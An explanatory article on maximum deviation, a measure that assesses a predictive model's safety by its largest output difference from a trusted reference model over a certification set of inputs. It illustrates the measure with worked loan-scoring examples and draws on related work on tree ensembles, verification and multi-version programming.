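# Maximum deviation: assessing a model's safety by its largest difference from a trusted reference model

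## What maximum deviation measures

Maximum deviation is a measure for assessing the safety of a predictive model. It is the largest difference between the outputs of that model (the *assessed model*) and those of a second model that people already regard as safe (the *reference model*), over every input the assessed model might receive. The measure comes from *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a paper by Wei, Nair and four colleagues, all at IBM Research, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022.

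### Models and their test scores

A supervised learning model is a function that takes a list of features, such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns an output. Training fits the function to past examples with recorded right answers. For yes-or-no questions, most models first produce a score, such as a 0.85 probability that a lender should approve the loan, and a threshold then turns the score into a decision. Maximum deviation compares scores, because two decisions can only agree or disagree.

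Developers usually judge a finished model on a test set, which consists of past cases that they kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of these cases it gets right. Accuracy is an average, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the general point that the largest groups in a sample dominate averages. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 applicants, 20 of whom have an unusual combination of features. A model that is wrong about all 20 and right about everyone else has an accuracy of 99.8%.

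Breaking the average down by group helps if the groups are big enough to measure. A clinical risk model can rank patients well overall while its rate of missed cases differs sharply between groups, according to *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing such models. But an audit that finds no gap doesn't show that none exists, because the group may have been too small for the test to detect one. And some combinations of features never appear in the test set.

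Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, examined models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards an open edge such as a river bank. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. An earlier model, trained on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, did lower it for some inputs, but still reached about 84% accuracy because the data included few such inputs. Kumar trained new models on the same 7,291 sites and checked them with a solver, a program that reasons about all possible inputs at once. One model with 82.5% accuracy broke a rule against predicting sliding under weak shaking at sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge. Only four training sites met those conditions, so the fault could barely affect the model's accuracy.

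In medicine the rare inputs are often the ones that matter most. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die. One of its datasets has 21,139 patients, of whom about 13% died. The test set holds 15% of the records, so roughly 420 deaths have to represent every way such a patient can decline. The researchers therefore made new cases by taking the records of real patients with healthy readings and pushing vital signs such as breathing rate into dangerous ranges. Two common models built from decision trees, XGBoost and AdaBoost, hardly responded, despite good results on the original test set. A third, a random forest, responded to most of the vital signs but did not respond to critically fast breathing.

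These cases were synthetic. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507, and the researchers labelled the rest from published medical ranges, so some labels may be open to dispute. Even so, a risk score that stays flat while a patient's vital signs move far outside the normal range is hard to defend.

### Four kinds of model

How anyone can search for rare faults depends on what the model looks like inside.

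A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to an input, each on a single feature, such as whether the debt ratio is above 40%. Each path through the tests ends at a *leaf*, which has a fixed output. The leaves divide the possible inputs into regions that do not overlap, each with a single output.

An *additive model* applies a separate function to each feature, adds the results, and converts the sum to a prediction, often a probability. Each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features, so a person can plot each function and see what it does. Small decision trees and additive models are the standard examples of *interpretable models*, meaning models whose structure a person can read.

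A *tree ensemble* combines the outputs of many decision trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes ensembles in which the majority of trees decides, such as random forests, from those in which some trees carry more weight than others, such as XGBoost. One small tree is easy to follow, but several hundred are too many for a person to read together, and their combined output can behave oddly within very small ranges of input. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble to estimate whether a breast mass is malignant. They held the other features at certain values and raised one measure of cell shape. Within a tiny range, the predicted risk dropped abruptly and then jumped back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. The researchers' search tool found similar jumps in almost every published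 model they tried. A test set is unlikely to include a case in so narrow a range.

A *black-box model* is one that people can query for outputs but whose structure they cannot see or cannot use.

### The optimisation problem

Wei and colleagues started from two questions: what does safety mean for a predictive model, and how exactly does interpretability help? Earlier writers had called interpretable models inherently safe, on the grounds that people can inspect them, whereas a separate explanation of a black box may not match what the model really does. Wei and colleagues wanted to put this argument in quantitative terms. Their answer to the first question is a maximisation problem:

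$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x))$$

Here $x$ is a single input, $f$ is the assessed model and $f_0$ is the reference model. The *deviation function* $D$ measures how far apart the two models' outputs are for the same input, as a non-negative number. The *certification set* $C$ is the set of inputs to search, and it should include every input the model could meet, however unlikely. The maximum deviation is the largest value of $D$ over $C$. People have to choose $f_0$, $D$ and $C$, and the result depends on all three.

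The reasoning behind the formula is that a predictive model can do serious harm through a grossly unexpected output, and that such outputs tend to occur at inputs the training data represent poorly. If the reference model captures expected behaviour, the input where the two models differ most is a sensible place to look for them. Wei and colleagues say interpretability helps because a readable structure makes the maximum easier to compute.

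The search for the maximum deviation varies only the input $x$. The models $f$ and $f_0$ are finished before it begins and stay fixed throughout. Robust training also involves a worst case, but it fits a new model to make the worst-case loss as small as possible. Kumar's solver also examines finished models, but it compares each one with rules written by an engineer instead of with a reference model.

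Computing the maximum deviation does not require knowing the correct answers. Test-set accuracy can be measured only on cases with recorded outcomes, but the deviation between two models can be computed for any input, so the search can reach combinations of features that nobody has yet observed. However, deviation measures disagreement between the models, not error. If both models make the same mistake on an input, the deviation there is zero.

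### A loan example

Suppose a lender has long used a small decision tree, the reference model, to estimate the probability that it should approve a loan. The tree uses only the debt ratio, which is the share of an applicant's income that goes to paying debts. It gives 0.90 for ratios up to 40% and 0.20 for higher ones. The lender is considering replacing it with a tree that uses only income and gives 0.85 for high incomes and 0.30 for low ones. The deviation function is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, and the certification set contains every combination of debt ratio and income.

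Each tree has two leaves, so every possible applicant falls into one of four groups, and within a group both outputs are constant.

| Debt ratio | Income | Reference tree | New tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | High | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Up to 40% | Low | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Above 40% | High | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Above 40% | Low | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The maximum deviation is 0.65, but the average difference over past applicants could be much smaller. If there were 1,000 past applicants, with 600 in the first row, 15 in the second, 5 in the third and 380 in the fourth, the mean difference between the trees would be about 0.08. If the lender approved everyone with a score above 0.5, the trees would reach the same decision for 980 of them. The new tree ignores debt altogether, but it looks like a close substitute for the old one on these figures because high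 earners in the sample tend to have low debt ratios.

A *maximising input* is an input at which the deviation reaches its maximum. An applicant with a high income and a debt ratio of 45% is one, and so is every other applicant in the third row, because the trees give them all the same two scores.

With four groups, every case can be checked. Larger models often have far too many combinations for that, so the analyst has to work with bounds. A *lower bound* is a deviation found at an actual input. If the analyst runs both trees on a single applicant with low debt and a low income and gets a difference of 0.60, the maximum over the whole certification set must be at least 0.60. An applicant from the third row would raise the lower bound to 0.65, but if the sample contains nobody from that row, the bound stays at 0.60 however many applicants the analyst tries. Wei and colleagues saw the same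 effect in real data when they compared additive models with a reference tree on lending and income records. They found larger deviations once the search moved beyond the points in the test set.

An *upper bound* is a number that the deviation provably does not exceed anywhere in the certification set. Sampling applicants cannot establish one here, because an applicant outside the sample might have a larger deviation, so the analyst needs an argument that covers every input. Suppose the analyst knows the reference tree but nothing about the new model except that it returns probabilities between 0 and 1. Where the reference gives 0.90, the new model could differ by at most 0.90, by returning 0. Where the reference gives 0.20, it could differ by at most 0.80, by returning 1. The upper bound is therefore 0.90, and together with the lower bound it places the maximum between 0.60 and 0.90.

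The analyst can narrow the range by looking inside the new model, whose leaves contain only the values 0.30 and 0.85. The difference therefore cannot exceed 0.60 where the reference gives 0.90, or 0.65 where it gives 0.20, so the upper bound falls to 0.65. Once the analyst has also found an applicant with a difference of 0.65, the lower and upper bounds are equal, and the maximum is exactly 0.65.

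### Why the input matters as much as the number

The lender cannot tell from a maximum deviation of 0.65 which tree is wrong, or whether either is. Wei and colleagues say that a large value need not indicate a safety risk, since one model may have picked up a useful pattern that the other lacks. They therefore think it too simple to treat maximum deviation as one more metric to optimise when choosing between models. A large value may be reason enough to investigate further, and they consider the maximising inputs of as much practical interest as the maximum itself because an investigation can start from them.

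In the loan example, the two trees differ most for applicants with a high income and a debt ratio above 40%, and a credit officer can judge whether the income should outweigh the debt. If it should not, the new tree has a serious fault, and the lender knows which applicants it affects. If it sometimes should, the old tree is too crude, because it gives everyone above 40% the same 0.20. The maximum deviation is 0.65 in both cases, so the lender can't tell from that figure alone which tree needs correcting.

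An analyst who looks only at the maximum can also miss other large differences, such as the 0.60 in the second row of the table, where the new tree would turn away people with low incomes and little debt. To catch these, Wei and colleagues suggest finding the maximum separately within subsets of the inputs, such as age groups. Another option is DeltaXplainer, a method from *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), which labels a sample of inputs according to whether two models agree on them, fits a decision tree to those labels, and turns the branches that predict disagreement into readable rules. For the two loan trees, with a good enough sample, the rules would identify both the high earners with heavy debts and the low earners with little debt. But DeltaXplainer can miss a region of disagreement that its sample does not reach.

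## The reference model, the measure of difference and the set of inputs

With a different reference model, deviation function or certification set, the lender's maximum deviation might not be 0.65, and it might occur for different applicants.

### The reference model

A reference model takes the same inputs as the assessed model and returns the same kind of output. Wei and colleagues describe three places to find one.

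Some fields already have a trusted model, which need not come from machine learning. US lenders use the FICO credit score, and doctors estimate the risk of stroke with a points system called CHADS2. Thousands of practitioners have worked with such systems for decades and understand them well. A new model may predict better, but experts will want an explanation for any large departure from the old one before they accept it. A credit score is not a probability, so an analyst has to convert it before using it as the reference, for example by looking up how often borrowers with that score repaid their loans.

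Elsewhere, developers can train an interpretable model and ask experts to check it. Engineers in semiconductor factories like decision trees because they can explain them to their superiors. They accept a tree only if the features it uses, such as pressures, gas flows and temperatures, make sense for the manufacturing step. For wind turbines, there is some data on past failures, and engineers can add what they know about which components are likely to fail.

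The remaining option is a model with a long record of testing and use. An online retailer may recommend products with a tree ensemble that nobody can read in full but that has run for a long time without trouble. When the retailer retrains it on newer data, the old version can serve as the reference for the new one, much as a regulator-approved medical device can serve as the reference for its update. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use a validated neural network as the reference for a pruned version, which engineers have made smaller by removing parts of the network. They point out that it is hard to specify what a neural network should do, and comparatively easy to require that it behave like an older one.

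The search for the maximum deviation often ends at inputs that never occurred, and a reference model's long record provides no evidence about those. If the reference model is a small decision tree, experts can at least read what it returns for those inputs.

The simplest reference is a constant, such as zero or the average prediction. The maximum deviation is then the distance from that constant to the assessed model's farthest output. The lender's new tree has an average score of 0.63 over the 1,000 past applicants, and its only outputs are 0.85 and 0.30, so its maximum deviation from the average is 0.33, which occurs for every applicant with a low income. This result is unrelated to debt, because a constant doesn't specify how debt should affect the score.

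The table below compares the new tree with four references. The first two are the old debt tree and the constant. The third is a debt tree with an exception, which gives people with high incomes and heavy debts 0.60 instead of 0.20. The fourth is a tree that, like the new one, uses only income. It gives 0.80 for high incomes and 0.35 for low ones.

| Reference model | Debt up to 40%, high income | Debt up to 40%, low income | Debt above 40%, high income | Debt above 40%, low income | Maximum deviation |
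|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old debt tree | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Debt tree with exception | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Constant 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Income-only tree | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The exception lowers the maximum only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.60, but the maximising inputs are completely different. A credit officer who starts from them will look at low earners with little debt and may never get to the high earners with heavy debts. Yet the two debt trees are hard to tell apart on past data, because they differ for only 5 of the 1,000 past applicants and so their accuracy differs by at most half a percentage point.

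Several models often have nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call such a collection a *Rashomon set*. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models of a given class whose error on test data is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error. Models in the set can still disagree about individual cases. According to *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), people with identical features can receive opposite classifications depending only on which near-optimal model an auditor selects. Good accuracy is therefore a weak reason for choosing a model as the reference, and the choice also needs support from expert review or long experience.

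Work on Rashomon sets also uses a quantity called *discrepancy*, which is easy to confuse with maximum deviation. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes it as the worst-case rate of disagreement between the reference model and any other model in the set. Computing discrepancy means searching over models and counting disagreements in a dataset, whereas computing maximum deviation means searching over inputs with both models fixed. The lender's two original trees reach different decisions for only 20 of the 1,000 past applicants (2%), but their maximum deviation is 0.65.

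Wei and colleagues suggest that using more than one reference may help. The analyst can repeat the search for each reference and compare the maximising inputs, or look for inputs where the assessed model is far from all the references at once:

$$\max_{x \in C} \; \min_i \; D(f(x), f_0^{(i)}(x))$$

Here $f_0^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th reference, and each input's value is its smallest deviation from any reference. With the two debt trees as references, low earners with little debt have a value of 0.60, because the new tree's prediction for them conflicts with both references. High earners with heavy debts have a value of only 0.25. The references' predictions for these applicants conflict with each other, so the lender must decide what it expects before it can call the new tree wrong.

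For some tasks, nobody can write a reference that covers every situation. General rules for driving a car are hard to state, for example, but a car should stop or turn if there is an obstacle ahead. Wei and colleagues propose spot checks, in which analysts pick difficult situations and compare the model with a simple reference that applies only to them. Kumar's rules for earthquake sites are also narrow. One covers only sites where the groundwater is more than 5 m down, and it forbids predicting sliding there. This limit is cautious, because earlier research had found that effects at the surface become negligible once the groundwater is 3 to 4 m down. Kumar fitted the limits to Christchurch and advises engineers to reset them for other places, so even a narrow reference may not work elsewhere.

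The income-only tree in the table shows how someone could misuse the method. The new tree does not use debt, but the maximum deviation is only 0.05 because the reference does not use debt either. Wei and colleagues warn that people could deliberately choose a reference that hides the assessed model's faults. They recommend transparent documentation with guarantees about where the reference came from. An outsider could then notice that the reference leaves out debt, provided they can read the reference and know what to look for.

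### The deviation function

For models that return a single number, Wei and colleagues set conditions on the deviation function $D(y, y_0)$, where $y$ is the assessed model's output and $y_0$ is the reference model's:

- $D(y, y_0) = 0$ whenever $y = y_0$.
- $D$ never decreases as $y$ rises above $y_0$, and never decreases as $y$ falls below it.

They need these conditions for their exact method for additive models, but they also think any sensible measure should meet them. Most do, but a measure for circular quantities, such as wind direction, does not. If the reference model forecasts 10°, a forecast of 190° is as wrong as possible, while a forecast of 350° is only 20° off.

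Symmetry, $D(y, y_0) = D(y_0, y)$, may also be desirable, so that the measure favours neither model. Any increasing function of the absolute difference that starts at zero has all these properties, including $|y - y_0|^p$ for any $p > 0$. For single outputs, $p$ affects the size of the maximum but not where it occurs, because the largest absolute difference also has the largest $p$-th power.

A lender that loses more from a bad loan than from a lost customer may have good reason to give up symmetry and count only cases where the new tree's score is higher than the old one's, with $D = \max(0, y - y_0)$. This function still meets both conditions. The maximum is 0.65, for high earners with heavy debts. If the lender counts only lower scores, the maximum is 0.60, for low earners with little debt. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) explains that the measure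 should depend on the goal. Checking whether the outputs are equal or taking the absolute difference is enough to find where two models disagree, but finding the direction of disagreement requires a signed difference. A signed difference can be negative, so it cannot serve as $D$, but two one-sided searches provide the same information.

None of these functions depends on the threshold that turns scores into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions even though they differ by only 0.02, while scores of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same decision even though they differ by 0.40.

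The scale of the outputs can matter more than the formula. Many models for yes-or-no questions compute the *log-odds*, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and then convert it to the probability $p$. The log-odds is 0 when $p$ is 0.50, falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0, and rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The table shows four pairs of scores on both scales, the last two from the loan example.

| Reference score | Assessed score | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
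|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 3.1 |

The gap between 0.50 and 0.60 is about five times the gap between 0.001 and 0.02 when measured in probability, but about a seventh of it when measured in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, a model that gives 0.02 instead of 0.001 is about as far off as the new loan tree when it gives 0.30 instead of 0.90.

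Either ranking can be right. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group of 10,000 people the same risk of a disease. Changing that score from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the expected number of cases from 5,000 to 6,000, whereas changing it from 0.001 to 0.02 raises the number from 10 to 200. The first change adds more cases, and it is also the larger one on the probability scale. But the second is a twentyfold increase, and if a hospital scans everyone whose risk is above 1%, it scans all 10,000 people instead of none. A hospital worried about such errors should compare log-odds.

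With log-odds, however, the maximum deviation can be infinite and therefore useless. If all the training cases in a tree's leaf had the same answer, the leaf may return a probability of exactly 1, which corresponds to infinite log-odds. The deviation is then infinite wherever the other model returns less than 1. In their case studies, Wei and colleagues used the absolute difference between probabilities as $D$, but they switched to log-odds for detailed plots because the probability scale squeezes together differences near 0 and 1. The analyst cannot always choose the scale, because when both models are additive, Wei and colleagues' exact method has to measure the difference on the scale on which the models add up their features. For two logistic regression models, that is the log-odds scale.

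A model that chooses between $M$ classes returns one score for each class. Wei and colleagues suggest adding up a separate deviation for each class:

$$D(y, y_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} D_k(y_k, y_{0k})$$

One measure of difference is $\sum_k |y_k - y_{0k}|^p$, and the choice of $p$ can change which input has the largest deviation. For example, suppose a model has four classes. On one input, two of its scores differ from the reference by 0.5 each and the other two agree. On another, all four differ by 0.3. With $p = 1$ the totals are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second input has the larger deviation. With $p = 2$ they are 0.50 and 0.36, so the first does. A higher $p$ gives more weight to large differences in a few classes relative to moderate differences in many.

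Some models can also abstain and pass a case to a person, which leaves no output to compare. Wei and colleagues therefore assign every abstention a fixed deviation $d$, which is above zero but below the largest value that $D$ can take. Setting $d$ below the deviation of a typical bad output rewards a model for abstaining when it is uncertain. However, the maximum does not depend on how often the model abstains. Suppose the lender sets $d$ at 0.30 and the new tree abstains for the two groups where it differs most from the old one. Its maximum deviation falls from 0.65 to 0.30. A useless model that abstains for every applicant would also have a maximum of 0.30, so the lender also needs to know how often the model abstains.

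### The certification set

Even very unlikely inputs belong in the certification set. Wei and colleagues give the example of a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C, which is rare but can occur in severe hypothermia. The set may also extend beyond the training data. If developers trained a model on records of men and a hospital wants to use it for women, the certification set should include women.

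Adding inputs to the set can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. An upper bound for a set is therefore also valid for any subset. If an irregular set is hard to search, the analyst can enclose it in a simpler one and search that instead, though the resulting bound may be higher than necessary.

For tabular data with a moderate number of features, the certification set can be the whole input space. Each numerical feature can take any value in its range, each categorical feature can take any of its categories, and every combination is allowed. This set is the Cartesian product of the features' possible values. With two numerical features, it is a rectangle.

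This doesn't work well for images, because most combinations of pixel values don't form a recognisable picture. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, searched for pairs of images on which a tree ensemble trained to recognise handwritten digits gave different answers. In one pair, the ensemble classified one image as a 3 and the other as an 8, but both were meaningless blobs. Such a pair reveals little about how the ensemble handles real handwriting.

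Wei and colleagues therefore also use sets that stay within a chosen distance of real data:

$$C = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \{x : \|x - x_i\|_p \le r\}$$

The certification set is the union of *balls* of radius $r$, one around each data point $x_i$. The data need no labels. In the case studies, distance is the largest change in any single feature ($p = \infty$), with numerical features rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000, a radius of 0.5 lets the search change each applicant's income by up to $20,000 and, at the same time, every other numerical feature by up to half a standard deviation. A radius of 0 leaves only the data points, and an unlimited radius gives the whole input space.

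*One-hot encoding* turns a categorical feature into several columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Changing a loan's purpose from "car" to "small business" changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Distance here is the largest change in any column, so the new input is at a distance of exactly 1. At a radius of 0.999, the search can move every numerical feature by almost a standard deviation but cannot change a single category. At a radius of 1, it can change all the categories at once, each to any other. The maximum deviation can therefore jump at $r = 1$. This jump comes from the encoding and the measure of distance, and does not mean that the assessed model behaves differently beyond that point. If distance were the sum of the changes in all columns ($p = 1$), each change of category would add 2, so the search could be allowed to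 change one category but not all of them.

An analyst who wants a separate maximum deviation for each subgroup can use the leaves of the reference tree as the subgroups. If the subgroups cover the whole set of inputs, the largest of their maxima is the overall maximum.

### Why likelihood plays no part

A certification set can depend on which inputs are possible, but not on how often they occur. The ball around one very unusual applicant is as large as the ball around an applicant who resembles thousands of others. This is deliberate. Harmful outputs often occur because the data contained no sign of them, so Wei and colleagues think a safety measure should depend as little as possible on the distribution of the data. They accept that the maximum may be higher than necessary as a result. A measure that gave rare inputs less weight would be less conservative, but might offer a weaker guarantee.

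Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue instead that requirements for a neural network should cover only the *data manifold*, the distribution of inputs that the network will encounter in operation. They see no reason to require any particular behaviour for inputs outside it. They admit that in most cases nobody can define the manifold precisely, and that the usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training inputs.

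The two positions are close in principle. If a hospital will one day admit a patient whose temperature is 27 °C, that patient belongs to both the manifold and the certification set. In practice the positions can differ greatly, because small regions around the training data will leave this patient out unless the data include a similar case. Wei and colleagues say that the radius does not have to be small. Their position is the better default for a safety assessment, since leaving out a real patient is a worse mistake than including an input that never arrives. However, people then have to examine more maximising inputs that may turn out to be irrelevant.

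### Impossible inputs

Some inputs are impossible, not just improbable. The Adult Income dataset, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, records a person's sex and their relationship to others in the household. If "husband" means a married man, no record can describe a female husband, but the search in Wei and colleagues' experiments combined features freely and produced one. These features contributed little to the deviation. In loan data, formulas link the debt-to-income ratio to the borrower's income, the interest rate and the instalments. The search changed these features separately, and the researchers could not tell whether the resulting combinations were consistent.

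Including impossible inputs can make the maximum deviation too high. An upper bound remains valid without them, because removing inputs cannot raise the maximum, but a lower bound may not. For example, if the analyst found a deviation of 0.8 on an input describing a female husband, the models may not differ that much for any real person.

Before excluding such inputs, the analyst should check that they cannot reach the model. A clerk who ticks the wrong box can record a husband as female, and the model will score that record unless the software rejects it.

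Excluding inputs can change the result considerably. Suppose the lender sends all high earners with debt ratios above 40% to a loan officer, so that neither tree ever scores them. It is then sound to remove this group from the certification set. The maximum deviation falls from 0.65 to 0.60, and the largest difference is now among low earners with little debt. If the analyst instead removes the group because only 5 of the 1,000 past applicants belonged to it, the maximum also falls to 0.60, but the new tree will still give these people a score of 0.85.

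Most recent work on keeping searches realistic comes from related problems, such as the search for *counterfactuals*, changes to an applicant's features that would reverse a decision. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes how a search that optimises a single score without checking plausibility can recommend unrealistic changes that score highly. A search for the maximum deviation also optimises a single score, so it has the same weakness.

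Explicit rules are the most direct remedy. The method in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) lets users fix some features, allow others to move in only one direction, and restrict the permitted values, without changing how the method represents the ensemble. Such a system could easily include a rule against female husbands, but someone would have to write it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks that alter table data to fool a model. In 14 of them, researchers used their knowledge of the field to write rules by hand. Another 13 relied on indirect methods, mostly generative models trained to imitate the data, and these often fail to reproduce complicated links between features.

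Software can also extract rules from data. *CaFA* (2025) extracts denial constraints, which are database rules that forbid certain combinations of values. It accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training samples break it. This tolerance is sensible for handling errors in the data, but risky in a safety assessment. Only 0.5% of the lender's past applicants had high incomes and debt ratios above 40%, so a rule forbidding this combination would pass the same test.

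Outlier detectors have a similar problem. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* can also limit an input's anomaly score. The score comes from an isolation forest, a set of randomly built trees in which unusual points tend to end up alone after a few splits. The limit excludes nonsensical inputs, but it may also exclude real but unusual ones, such as the hypothermic patient.

For images and other complex data, it is rarely practical to define the set of inputs with hand-written rules. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to represent realistic changes to the input, and verifies a neural network over the inputs that the generative model can produce. The guarantee covers only those inputs, so its usefulness in practice depends on how well the generative model has learned real-world changes.

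Varshney and colleagues tested two ways of keeping a search close to the data. The search looked for two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as protected attributes, but receive confident and opposite predictions from a tree ensemble. One method finds boxes in the input space that contain no data points and excludes them. The other estimates how common each feature's value is, multiplies these estimates together, and looks for the pair with the highest product. Without either method, the average distance between the data and the nearest part of the region found was 0.57. Excluding empty boxes reduced it to 0.31, preferring common values reduced it to 0.26, and using both reduced it to 0.17.

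For maximum deviation, excluding empty boxes is dangerous. If the lender's sample had contained no high earners with heavy debts, the method could have removed the applicants on whom the two loan trees differ most. Preferring common values is safer because it ranks inputs without removing any. An analyst could keep the full certification set, choose a worrying deviation, such as 0.5, and look for the most typical input that reaches it.

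The ranking depends on an accurate estimate of what is typical, and multiplying shares provides one only if the features are independent. In the lender's data, 61.5% of past applicants have debt ratios up to 40% and 39.5% have low incomes. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate of 24% for applicants with both, but the true figure is 1.5%. For high earners with heavy debts, the estimate is 23% and the true figure is 0.5%. Varshney and colleagues found that the method works less well when features depend strongly on one another, so they added the search for empty boxes.

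## Why a small maximum deviation can be evidence of safety

The idea of safety behind maximum deviation comes from earlier work by Kush Varshney, one of the IBM researchers who proposed the measure. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) takes its definition from engineering, where people make a system safer by reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harm. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a badly targeted advertisement is not a safety problem. *Risk* is the average severity to expect when people know how likely each outcome is. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge, and can mean that nobody knows how likely the outcomes are.

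Ordinary training reduces risk by choosing a model with a small average error on past examples. Where there are few or no examples, the data barely constrain the model, and its outputs depend on assumptions built into that type of model. A linear model, for instance, extends a straight line far beyond the last data point. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model that predicts which IBM employees will resign within six months. If the data include an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar, the prediction for that person depends entirely on such assumptions. In that project, people checked rare cases by hand. Finding the maximum deviation involves searching for inputs like this one before the model receives them.

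### From a bound on deviation to a bound on harm

Varshney (2022), in the talk *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, presented maximum deviation under the heading "Certifying safety". Certifying anything about harm from a bound on deviation takes four assumptions:

- **Acceptable reference:** the harm from the reference model's outputs is acceptable for every input in the certification set.
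- **Limited growth of harm:** moving an output away from the reference's output adds at most $L$ times the deviation to the harm, where $L$ is a fixed number.
- **Complete certification set:** every input that the model meets in use belongs to the set.
- **True upper bound:** the deviation does not exceed the reported number, $B$, anywhere in the set.

Let $h(x, y)$ be the harm that results from giving output $y$ for input $x$. Then for every input the model meets,

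$$h(x, f(x)) \;\le\; h(x, f_0(x)) + L \cdot D(f(x), f_0(x)) \;\le\; h(x, f_0(x)) + L \cdot B$$

The left-hand inequality is the assumption about how harm grows. The right-hand one holds because $x$ is in the certification set and $B$ is an upper bound on the deviation there. If the search has found the exact maximum, $B$ is the maximum deviation. The harm from the assessed model is therefore at most the harm from the reference plus $L$ times the maximum deviation.

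Suppose the lender gives each applicant a credit limit of $20,000 multiplied by the score, and loses at most that limit if the borrower defaults. Raising a score by 0.05 adds at most $1,000 to the possible loss, so $L$ is $20,000. The old debt tree's highest score is 0.90, for a possible loss of $18,000. If a new model has a maximum deviation of 0.05 from the old tree, the lender cannot lose more than $19,000 on any applicant, however unusual. With a maximum deviation of 0.65, the possible loss on an applicant the old tree scores at 0.20 could rise from $4,000 to $17,000.

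Because the inequality holds for each input, it also holds for the average over any mix of applicants, so the lender doesn't need to know who will apply. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's terms, the bound limits the added harm even when the probabilities are unknown.

Whether the certification set is complete depends on how the analyst defines it. Whether $B$ is a true upper bound depends on the search method, which has to allow for rounding errors in the software that runs the model. The assumptions about the reference and about harm need other evidence, because comparing two models' outputs cannot test them.

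### A reference outside its usual range

Experts may have good reasons to trust a reference model on ordinary cases but none to trust it on extreme ones, where the search for the maximum deviation often ends. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments on the Adult Income data, the reference was a decision tree with eight leaves that used only marital status, education, and capital gains and losses. The assessed model was a logistic regression, a simple additive model. When the certification set was the whole input space, one of the largest deviations was for a 17-year-old with the lowest level of schooling in the data, one hour of paid work a week and large capital gains. The tree gave this person a 0.965 probability of a high income because it gave that probability to everyone in a leaf with high capital gains, regardless of age or working hours.

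Wei and colleagues consider this combination improbable but not impossible, and say such disagreements may be a reason to be cautious about using either model. If the assessed model had also returned 0.965, the deviation would have been zero, but that would have been no more reassuring, because 0.965 would still have lacked evidence.

To check that the reference is safe, experts can inspect its outputs across the whole certification set. This is practical for a decision tree with eight leaves but not for an old ensemble with several hundred trees. Alternatively, the analyst can restrict the set to inputs for which experts will vouch for the reference. The bound on harm then holds only for those inputs, so the people who run the model need another safeguard for the rest, such as sending them to a person.

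### Faults that both models share

When both models make the same mistake and the deviation is zero, the harm inequality still holds because the reference model causes the same harm. However, the assumption that the reference model's harm is acceptable fails, and the comparison does not reveal this.

Software engineers have long faced the same problem. They sometimes have several teams write the same critical program independently, then compare the outputs to make the software more reliable. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, two programs would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such mistakes are unrelated. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had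 to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared each version's outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and many of these were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson also criticised earlier experiments that had counted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, because those experiments could have missed every shared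 error.

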